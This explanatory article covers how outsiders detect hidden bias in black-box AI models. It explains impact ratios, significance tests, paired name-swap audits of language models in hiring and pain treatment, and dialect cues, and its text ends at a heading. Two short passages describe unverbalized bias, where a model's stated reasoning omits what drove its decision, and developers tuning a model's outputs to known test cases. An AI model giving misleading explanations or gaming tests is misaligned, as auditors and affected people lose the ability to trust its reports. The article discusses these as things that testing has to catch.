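# Detecting hidden bias in black-box AI models

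## What hidden bias is and what an outsider can observe

AI models used by employers, banks and public agencies may determine which job applications a recruiter reads, what interest a borrower pays or which benefit claims an official checks. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90 percent of US employers screen or rank job applicants with algorithms. Some of the models are scoring systems, which turn a fixed set of facts about a person into a number. Others are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which write replies to requests in ordinary language. The public also consults language models directly about politics, shopping and many other subjects.

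Hidden bias is a systematic effect of some attribute on a model's outputs that no single output reveals and that the model does not disclose. The attribute may be a trait such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination, and people who share such a trait form a protected group. It may also be a dialect, a political party or a brand. A model of either kind can have a hidden bias that makes it treat groups of people differently, or favour a political view or a company's products. For example, a rejected applicant never learns what the model would have decided about the same application under another name.

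Most people who look for hidden bias have black-box access. They can send a model inputs and see its outputs, but they cannot see its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour) or its internal activity. White-box access lets someone inspect or alter both.

### Two senses of bias

In the statistical sense, bias means that an attribute shifts a model's outputs in a consistent direction over many cases. Consistency matters because language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can accept an application on one run and reject it on the next. A rejection caused by this randomness is bad luck, but the model is biased if such rejections happen more often to people with a particular attribute.

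In its moral sense, bias means a systematic difference that is unfair, but many systematic differences are fair. For example, a model that estimates the risk of breast cancer should give women higher scores than men. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, points out that the purpose of many applications is to treat different people differently. It reserves the word "discrimination" for treatment that systematically disadvantages one social group.

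A test can establish bias only in the statistical sense. The tester measures a difference between outputs and estimates how easily chance could have produced it. Suppose a screening model passes fewer applicants who have a two-year gap in their work history. A careful tester can measure that effect to within a percentage point. Whether it is unfair depends on how well such gaps predict poor work, who tends to have them (parents, people who have been ill), and a judgement about which of those facts should count. People may differ on that judgement even when they accept all the same figures.

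A model's outputs do not show where a bias came from. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Friedman and Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems by origin in 1996: institutions and practices older than the system, technical constraints, and the setting in which people use it. An outsider normally sees only the combined result. Intentions are even harder to observe, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which is awkward because much of US law takes intent into account.

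US employment law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), for instance, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both put Black applicants and employees at a disadvantage.

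A gap in outcomes does not by itself decide a disparate-impact case. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Justice Department, Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) sets out the steps. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the gap. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. Statistics about a model's outputs are mainly relevant to the first step.

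### How a bias stays hidden

Removing race and sex from a model's inputs does not remove their influence, because other inputs carry some of the same information. A proxy is an input that is correlated with a protected trait but is not one itself. For example, a résumé screener with no field for sex can still mark down graduates of a women's college. Other proxies can be much harder to spot. The hiring-software company pymetrics scored applicants on how they played a set of online games, which contain no overt demographic information, and tried to remove bias from every model it built. Bommasani and colleagues still found racial gaps at some positions that were large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines.

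A bias can also be too small to notice. If a model selects 50 percent of one group and 48 percent of another, someone who reads a hundred of its decisions won't notice the gap. Yet among 500,000 applicants from the less favoured group, it means 10,000 fewer people are selected. A tester would need roughly 9,800 applicants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual threshold of statistical significance.

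Other effects appear only in some contexts. A screener might accept every strong application and refuse every weak one, whatever the applicant's age, but prefer younger people when the application is borderline. A tester who writes only strong and weak applications will find no bias. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a main reason why black-box testing misses failures outside the usual test sets.

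Opposite effects can cancel in an average. Bommasani and colleagues offer the case of software that recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses. Added together, the two sexes could have the same rate of success. (Pooled averages had concealed gaps in the pymetrics hiring data too.)

Language models add another difficulty because the reasons they give can omit something that influenced the decision. Many models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. A model might reject a résumé for thin experience, accept the identical résumé under a different name, and mention the name in neither explanation. Each explanation would seem sensible on its own. This is called unverbalized bias, where an attribute shifts the model's decisions without appearing as a reason in its chain of thought.

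### What each level of access permits

All of these biases come to light through comparison, and what an investigator can compare depends on what they can get hold of.

| What the investigator has | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Standard test sets; paired tests, which send the model two inputs that differ in one detail; questions to the model about its own decisions |
| Queries with probabilities | All of that, plus measuring how close the model came to a different answer |
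| Decision records | Comparing how real people from different groups fared |
| Documents about training | Reviewing the data, the training objectives and the developer's own tests; choosing better queries |
| Weights | Tracing an effect through the model's internal activity; searching efficiently for failures; retraining the model to see what emerges |

Querying a model requires the least cooperation from its developer. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* describes researchers who write programs to send a website repeated requests, set up fake user accounts, or recruit volunteers to record what a platform shows them. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit because it provides evidence about the system in use. They compare it with testing a firm's human recruiters, who would have to read many invented applications and could easily disguise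 their preferences. A tester can run the same applications through a model as often as needed. One weakness, which the Ada Lovelace Institute stresses, is that each test needs a specific hypothesis, so a test that finds no sex discrimination does not rule out other forms of discrimination. Another, raised by Casper and colleagues, is that a developer who knows the test in advance can adjust the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

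Some providers also return the probability that the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word). For example, a model might answer "yes" to two résumés, with a probability of 0.93 for one and 0.71 for the other. A tester who sees only the answers records no difference. That tester can estimate the probabilities by repeating each query and counting the answers, but a hundred repetitions give a probability near one half only to within about ten percentage points either way. Token probabilities are less useful when a model reasons at length before answering, because the probability of the final "yes" depends on the reasoning it has just produced. The tester then still has to repeat the query.

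*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses token probabilities to assess whether particular documents were in a model's training data. Where a company has trained a public model further on private data, the method compares the new model with the original. The paper classes access to token probabilities as black-box, while Casper and colleagues class it as grey-box, their term for a limited view of a system's inner workings.

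Decision records show what happened to actual applicants, while queries show how a model handles inputs that a tester made up. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a business that runs another company's model and holds the logs of its use, along with the system prompt (the standing instructions that the business gives the model). Decision records can reveal differences by race or sex only if somebody noted those details, and they do not show what would have happened to the same person with one detail changed.

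Documents can reveal a design decision that a tester might take years to infer. Cen and Alur report that around 2017, one formula behind Facebook's News Feed gave emotional "reactions" five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally promoted emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021. Someone who reviewed the training objectives early might have asked about this effect sooner. But the same data and training recipe can produce models that behave quite differently, so an investigator can use documents to form suspicions about a model but can seldom confirm them from documents alone.

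Access to a model's weights allows the most thorough tests. An investigator can calculate which small changes to an input would affect the output most, instead of trying changes one by one. They can also study the internal mechanisms behind a decision, or train the model further to bring out dormant behaviour. Outsiders rarely get this access. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading company's private model that gave auditors more than black-box access and limited documentation. How much access auditors need is still disputed.

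### Measuring a gap between groups

Once an investigator has decisions to count, from queries or from records, the arithmetic is short. The selection rate of a group is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. If $k_g$ of the $n_g$ people in group $g$ succeed, then

$$s_g = \frac{k_g}{n_g}.$$

The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, $h$:

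$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_h}.$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

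To judge whether chance could explain a gap, investigators commonly use the two-proportion z-test. It starts by supposing that both groups share one underlying selection rate, and estimates that rate by pooling them:

$$p = \frac{k_g + k_h}{n_g + n_h}, \qquad e = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_g} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n_h}}, \qquad z = \frac{s_h - s_g}{e}.$$

Here $e$ is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce, and $z$ is the observed gap divided by $e$. If the groups share one rate, $z$ falls beyond 1.96 in either direction about one time in twenty. Bommasani and colleagues count adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and $z$ is at least 1.96.

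In an invented example, a model selects 100 of 200 applicants in group A and 70 of 200 in group B. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, so the impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, which is below the threshold. The pooled rate $p$ is 170 / 400 = 0.425, $e$ is about 0.049, and $z$ is 0.15 / 0.049, or about 3.0. Chance would produce a gap at least this wide roughly once in 400 trials.

If the groups had only 20 people each, with 10 and 7 selected, the impact ratio would still be 0.70, but $z$ would fall to about 1.0 and the gap could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 people in each group and selection rates of 50 and 48 percent, the ratio is 0.96, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but $z$ is 2.8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An investigator who reports only one of the two figures can therefore overstate or understate the evidence of bias. The $z$ test assumes that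 the decisions concern separate people, so paired tests need a different calculation.

The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is now uncertain. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of an employer's likely intent, and so pressure employers to make decisions by race. In October, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (Law360) reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the June opinion did not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims. The impact ratio will remain usable as a measurement even if the Guidelines are rescinded.

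### Equal selection rates or equal error rates

Selection rates don't show whether the decisions were right. An alternative is to compare error rates: how often the model rejects suitable people in each group, and how often it accepts unsuitable ones. Some systems don't select anyone, so error rates are the only natural comparison. In the Gender Shades study, which the Ada Lovelace Institute describes, Buolamwini and Gebru ran labelled photographs through three companies' face-analysis services to measure how often each got a person's gender wrong. The services made the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

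Where both comparisons are possible, they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same decisions. In the earlier example, the model selected 100 applicants from group A and 70 from group B. Suppose that 100 applicants in group A would have done the job well but only 50 in group B, and that the model accepts 80 percent of suitable applicants and 20 percent of unsuitable ones in both groups. It then accepts 80 suitable and 20 unsuitable applicants from group A, and 40 suitable and 30 unsuitable applicants from group B. The model's error rates are the same for both groups, but the difference in selection rates still calls for scrutiny under the four-fifths rule.

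The conflict is general. Let $b$ be the share of a group that is suitable, $t$ the share of suitable people whom the model accepts and $f$ the share of unsuitable people whom it accepts. Then

$$s = b\,t + (1-b)\,f.$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for two groups but $b$ differs, the selection rates must also differ, unless $t = f$, in which case the model is no better than chance at telling suitable people from unsuitable ones. To select 100 people from group B as well, the model would have to accept 30 more. Even if those 30 included all 10 of the suitable people it had missed, the other 20 would be unsuitable, and the share of unsuitable people in group B that it accepts would rise from 20 to 33 percent.

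The comparison depends on how suitability is judged, which is often by past managers' ratings or by who stayed in the job. If those managers underrated people in group B, the true share of suitable applicants is higher than 50 in 200, and the model's error rates were never equal.

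## Changing one detail and comparing the decisions

In a paired test, the tester sends a model two inputs that differ in one detail, often the name on a job application, and compares the decisions. Both applicants have the same qualifications, so the tester doesn't have to judge who is suitable. If applicants with one kind of name do better across many pairs, the name is the cause.

The test has five steps.

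1. **Choose the cases.** The applications should resemble those the model will handle in use, and should include borderline ones.
2. **Change one detail.** The tester writes out each application twice, for instance once under a name common among White Americans and once under a name common among Black Americans. Everything else stays the same. Using several names for each group prevents one unusual name from deciding the result.
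3. **Collect the decisions.** The model receives each version separately, with the same instructions.
4. **Count the discordant pairs.** These are the pairs whose two versions receive different decisions. The tester counts those that favour each group.
5. **Test the difference.** If names have no effect, the discordant pairs should split about evenly between the two groups.

A single discordant pair proves little, because it may be due to the randomness in a language model's answers.

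The procedure also works on software that ranks people instead of accepting or rejecting them. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) apply it to a program that scores how closely a résumé matches a job description. Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They count a decision as changed when altering a résumé moves the candidate across the shortlist cutoff. In their worked example with 100 invented candidates, shortlists stayed within tolerance for every alteration, but a measure of movement within the ranking gave some borderline warnings.

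### Origins in hiring experiments

Social scientists devised paired tests to study human employers. In one early form, researchers sent pairs of actors, one White and one from a minority, to apply for the same job. But no two actors are identical, using them was expensive, and they knew the purpose of the study, which could affect how they behaved. Written applications solve all three problems.

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They adapted the résumés of real job seekers, using Boston résumés in Chicago and Chicago résumés in Boston. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and randomly gave one of each pair a distinctively Black name. They took the names from Massachusetts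 birth records and also asked people in Chicago which race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are statistically distinctive but which many people did not associate with Black men.

Employers called back 9.65 percent of applicants with White names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.67. Counted by advertisement, about 88 percent of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. Of the rest, 111 favoured White names and 46 favoured Black names. The gap was wider for stronger résumés, which raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for White names but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names.

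That experiment measured a labour market as a whole. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, wanted to identify the companies responsible. They sent about 83,600 applications to 108 large firms, choosing up to 125 entry-level jobs at each firm, each in a different county. They planned to send four pairs of applications for each job, with one Black name and one White name per pair. Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the White-named applicants and 23.0 percent of the Black-named ones.

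The impact ratio is 0.92, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but a gap of this size in so large a sample would almost never arise by chance. The gap also varied widely between firms, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and his co-authors identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about no more than one in twenty of the firms it flags. They found no overall gap between men and women, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

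The experiment also provides a little evidence about hiring software. Many large firms use hiring websites supplied by outside companies, and the racial gap varied little between suppliers. Kline and colleagues therefore think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between firms.

### Counting discordant pairs in a language model

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen language models act as hiring managers. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. The researchers told the models to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview. They ran the whole set through every model with the randomness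 setting at zero.

The oldest was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023. In 953 pairs it accepted only the White-named candidate, and in 443 it accepted only the Black-named one. In the other 22,628 pairs it treated both alike. The gap in selection rates depends only on the discordant pairs:

$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 0.0212,$$

or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such a gap. Let $b$ be the number of discordant pairs that favour one group and $c$ the number that favour the other. If names have no effect, each discordant pair is like the toss of a fair coin, and $b$ and $c$ should be close. The test statistic is

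$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

The subtraction of 1 is a small correction, needed because the test uses a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. Without a real effect, the result exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(510-1)^2}{1{,}396} = \frac{259{,}081}{1{,}396} \approx 186,$$

which is far beyond anything that chance would plausibly produce.

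The z-test for separate groups would waste much of this information. Google's Gemma-4-31B accepted only the White-named candidate in 193 pairs and only the Black-named one in 354, a gap of 0.67 points in favour of Black names. If a tester ignored the pairing and compared 24,024 White applicants with 24,024 Black ones, with about 53 percent accepted, $z$ would be roughly 1.5 and the tester would report no clear difference. McNemar's test on the pairs gives a $\chi^2$ of about 47, equivalent to a $z$ of nearly 7. Most of the variation among applicants comes from their qualifications and the jobs they apply for, and pairing removes it.

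McNemar's test assumes that every pair is independent, but four pairs that concern the same job may resemble one another. To account for this, Gao and his co-authors repeated the analysis by resampling whole job advertisements 2,000 times. This gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the correction did not overturn any of their conclusions.

### How many pairs a test needs

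A test can miss a real gap because it is too small. Testers commonly aim for 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of a stated size. The smallest gap that $n$ pairs can detect with that power is about

$$g = 2.80 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

a formula that Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, use in an audit of medical decisions. Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. For yes-or-no decisions, each difference is 1, −1 or 0. If a share $d$ of the pairs is discordant, then $s^2 = d - g^2$, and the formula becomes

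$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{d - g^2}{g^2}.$$

Suppose that 5 percent of pairs are discordant and the tester wants to detect a gap of 1 percentage point. Then

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{0.05 - 0.0001}{0.0001} \approx 3{,}900.$$

About 195 of those 3,900 pairs would be discordant, split roughly 117 to 78. With two separate groups and a selection rate near 50 percent, the tester would need about 39,000 applicants in each group to detect the same gap.

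Smaller gaps take many more pairs to detect, and a gap of half a point would take nearly 16,000. The number needed also rises with the share of discordant pairs, which a tester rarely knows in advance and has to estimate from a small trial. In Gao and colleagues' data, that share ranged from 2.3 percent for Gemma-4-31B to 15.2 percent for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Their 24,024 pairs could therefore detect a gap of about 0.3 points in Gemma but only about 0.7 points in Llama.

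### Which way the gaps run

The table shows seven of the fourteen models. A positive gap favours White names.

| Model | Released | Candidates accepted | Pairs where only the White name succeeded | Pairs where only the Black name succeeded | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
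| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 |

Of the thirteen models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names at the usual significance threshold, four showed no clear gap, and none significantly favoured White names. That threshold is too lenient for testing many models, because one unbiased model in twenty will appear biased by chance. Seven of the nine gaps remain significant after the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

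The results for sex are similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points. Ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and the other two showed no clear gap.

GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is almost the same as the 2.1-point gap that Kline and his co-authors measured among employers. (Gao and his co-authors give the employers' figure as 1.6.) But the model accepted 91 percent of candidates, while the employers contacted only 24 percent, so the same gap in points is a much smaller proportional disadvantage for the model's candidates. The model's impact ratio is about 0.98.

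Gao and his co-authors describe a reversal between generations of models, and suggest it was caused by the later stage of training, in which developers shape how a model responds to people. The later models do show a consistent pattern, but the older generation consists of one model, and another study found that GPT-3.5 leaned the other way. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews. They rewrote each application with names and pronouns for eight combinations of race and sex, and asked eight models to rate the candidates from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5, like most of the others, rated women and minority candidates moderately higher.

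That result persisted when they reworded the request, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 went through several versions, so the two studies may not have tested the same one. Or a single model may favour White names when given a short profile for an office job and minority names when given a teacher's full application. Either way, a tester cannot assume that a gap found in one task will have the same direction in another.

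### How a prompt can hide a gap

Short, artificial prompts may miss biases that appear in real use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compared simple and realistic versions of the same hiring test. Both used résumés from information technology workers, with names that signalled race and sex, and both told the model not to discriminate. The realistic version added details such as a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture copied from its careers page. Some versions also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

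In the simple test the gaps were small, at most about 2 points for the open-weight models. Adding details about Meta widened Mistral Small 24B's gap from about 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The largest gap in any condition was 12 points, and wherever gaps appeared they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the passages from Meta's careers page that mention people from varied backgrounds, which might have prompted the models to favour minorities.

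The acceptance rate may be part of the explanation. In the simple test, the four open-weight models accepted between 86 and 95 percent of candidates. A model that accepts 95 percent cannot show a gap much above 10 points even if every rejection falls on the same group, and in practice it has few borderline cases where a name could change the decision. With realistic details, the same four models accepted between 40 and 83 percent. Very low acceptance rates hide bias too. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the top-10-percent instruction, so the researchers had to relax it before they could measure anything. But the acceptance rate is probably not the full explanation, because Gemma-3 27B's rate fell only from 93 to 83 percent and the model still developed a gap. A tester could separate the effect of the acceptance rate from that of the realistic details by making the simple prompt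 stricter until the model accepts as many candidates as it does with the realistic one.

The gap under Meta's details disappeared when the three commercial models had to write a short explanation before deciding. It returned when the models were also told to be highly selective, though the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet for that condition. A company that tested one of these combinations but used another could easily have been misled about bias.

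The study was limited to about 110 résumés from a single occupation, and its prompts mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters supply. They were more realistic than the simple prompts but still differed from an actual hiring process.

### Checking a finding of no bias

When a test finds no bias, the model may be unbiased or the test may be too weak. One way to tell is to plant a bias of known size in the data and see whether the analysis recovers it.

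Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, included this check in a study of hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients are most urgent). An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minorities when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to know whether this would hold elsewhere. They took twelve base applications in each area and put forty different names on each. They sent 40,726 requests to five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, asking for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four applicants.

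The study's 36 comparisons, planned before data collection, covered three areas, three types of answer and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants). Even if the models had no bias, about two of these comparisons would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. After a correction for this, none remained significant. In hiring, the models accepted 56 percent of applications, and the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Hiring ratings favoured Black applicants by 0.047 points on a five-point scale, but this difference was also not significant after the correction.

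Vohra and Ravikiran tested the usual analysis by inserting artificial disparities into the triage rankings. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but with so much uncertainty that neither could be distinguished from zero. The disputed effects were about as small as these last two, so the test rules out large biases in the rankings but not small ones. Because the disparities were inserted into the rankings, the test checks only the analysis and cannot show whether the models associated the names with race.

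For hiring, the researchers collected another 12,000 ranked places. The larger sample shows that any penalty for Black applicants is at most about 0.05 of a rank position, which is smaller than the largest penalty in the charitable-aid study. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, because it limits how large the difference could be. For lending and triage, they could not exclude a penalty of the published size.

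The order of the list had an effect at least comparable to that of race or sex. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 of a rank position on average. In standardised units this is 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the data are insufficient to tell which is truly larger. A tester who always listed the White applicant first could mistake this effect for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided the problem by rotating the names so that each race appeared equally often in each position and at each level of quality.

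The researchers had a different problem in a side experiment on the wording of the instructions, where the schedule happened to assign Black names to weaker applications. Under the original wording, these averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for the applications with White names. As a result, rewording at first seemed to create a gap of 0.32 rating points against Black applicants. When the researchers compared the same applications under both kinds of name, the effect of the wording fell to 0.01. Testers can prevent this mistake by assigning names at random or by pairing every name with every application, but the method they choose has to hold in every subset they analyse separately.

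### Why such results differ

The 12-point gap and the near-zero gap contradict each other less than they seem to, because the studies used different models and prompts. Karvonen and Marks tested models from 2024 and 2025 with long, realistic prompts about particular companies, while Vohra and Ravikiran tested models from 2026 with minimal instructions and no company details. Karvonen and Marks also found little gap when they used simple prompts. The difference between the studies might come from the prompts, from improvements in the models, or from both. Test sensitivity is an unlikely explanation, since even a modest test should detect a 12-point gap. Running the realistic prompts on the newer models with the same résumés would test these explanations directly.

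Vohra and Ravikiran's test may not have been sensitive enough to find the gaps of about a point that Gao and his co-authors report. Both studies included Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points over 24,024 pairs in Gao's study. Vohra and Ravikiran had 120 yes-or-no hiring decisions per race from each model, far too few to detect such a gap in one model. Their main estimate pools all five models, so a one-point gap in one of them would move it by only 0.2 points.

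The result also depends on the choice of applications. The pooled hiring gap of 0.2 points amounts to roughly one decision in 600, and the narrow interval around it implies that the name hardly ever changed a decision. One reason might be that few of the base applications, of which there were only twelve, were borderline for these models. The estimate is precise for those twelve but is much weaker evidence about the applications a recruiter actually receives.

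Reasoning before answering reduced the gaps in both studies. Two of Vohra and Ravikiran's models rated Black applicants 0.075 points higher with reasoning off and 0.009 points higher with it on, though the researchers consider this comparison exploratory. Karvonen and Marks saw a similar reduction when the prompt included Meta's details, but the gap returned when they told the models to be selective.

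An employer should therefore test the model it uses with its own prompt and answer format, on applications like those it receives. A result from another configuration is a reason to investigate, but the gap in the employer's own setup may differ in both size and direction.

### An audit of pain treatment

Pain treatment is a hard case because doctors have no objective measure of pain, and US patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less treatment for it than White patients. A model trained on medical records and textbooks could repeat this pattern. Young and Matthews asked seventeen models to rate patients' pain and decide whether to prescribe opioids. They varied each patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them through a name, and compared each version with a White man who had the same condition, analysing 58,080 responses in total.

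They made 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies. Individually, 25 passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but none did after a correction for the whole set. Six differences remained significant under a less strict correction, applied within each model and type of case, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning switched on, offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

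The evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for prescriptions. On 50 cases written by a clinician, every difference in the ratings was smaller than about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. For opioid offers, the data could rule out only differences above about 16 percentage points. More than half of the model configurations on those cases offered opioids to at least 95 percent of the White men, so no other group could have a much higher rate.

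An early trial shows how a test's design can guarantee a finding of equality. The case descriptions included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10, and two of the four models copied that number every time, so their answers could not differ by race. The researchers removed the rating before the main study.

Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when they sent the identical prompt twice with different random seeds (numbers that fix the model's random choices). One model, gemma3 12B, changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9 percent of these repeats. When the patient's stated identity changed as well as the seed, the figure was 19.3 percent. Almost all of those changes would have happened anyway, so the second figure alone would make the effect of race or sex look much larger than it was. The differences between models were much greater, with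 between 6 and 93 percent of a model's responses recommending the high dose for the White man.

### What a name conveys

Besides race and sex, a name can suggest a family's income, a person's age or whether they were born abroad. If a model rates Emily above Lakisha, it might be responding to any of these. Which one doesn't matter much if the aim is only to find out whether applicants called Lakisha do worse, but it is important for explaining why they do, or for predicting how the model will treat a Black applicant called Emily.

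Researchers have tried to check whether employers respond to the social class that a name suggests, as well as to race. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to find the average education of mothers who chose each first name, and found little connection between this measure of class and callback rates. Kline and his co-authors compared individual names within each race and sex group and found no reliable differences, which suggests that employers were responding mainly to race and sex. These checks covered only human readers, and a language model trained on a vast amount of text may have learned associations with names that an employer would not. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from the social class that a name suggests, and that names also differ in how foreign they seem.

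The choice of individual names can also skew results. In the pain audit, gemma3 12B seemed to rate the pain of White men slightly lower than everyone else's. The study used two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but differed from Todd Walsh's by only 0.01. A tester who used only Greg Baker could have reported a bias against White men that was mostly a reaction to one name.

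A test also fails if the model does not connect the names with the intended groups. Gaebler and colleagues checked this by asking each model to state the applicants' race and sex. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time, and many of the exceptions were refusals or unusable replies from weaker models.

Changing the names on applications tests only the influence of names, however well the names are chosen. Gaebler and his co-authors imagine a system that deletes the name and pronouns before it evaluates an application, and so would pass every test that changes only those details. Yet when they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from the teachers' applications, language models could still infer both accurately from what was left.

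## Testing with dialect, accent and other indirect cues

A person's writing, voice and memberships can suggest their race or sex even when an application has no name on it. A model that is careful when a prompt mentions race may still react to these cues. Developers try to remove prejudice from language models by filtering their training text and by training them on people's ratings of their answers (human feedback). Both methods depend on somebody recognising the prejudice. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* that such training removes open racism, which most people recognise, but leaves subtler associations that nobody was looking for.

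Another possibility is that the model doesn't recognise that a prompt concerns race. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared a base model with a version trained to behave well. The trained version agreed less often with openly prejudiced statements. But when it had to attach either "black" or "white" to negative words, it chose "black" 91.4 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the base model. An unbiased model would choose it 50 percent of the time. When the prompts used names that signal race, the trained version's figure was 38.5 percent. The paper attributes the difference to the trained model reading the two ambiguous words as colours, so that its caution about race did not apply. The ambiguity also makes the 91.4 percent hard to interpret, because English links the colour black with bad things in phrases unrelated to race.

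Testers can avoid getting cautious answers from a model by signaling a group without naming it, or by naming the group but asking a question that does not seem to be about prejudice.

### The matched-guise test

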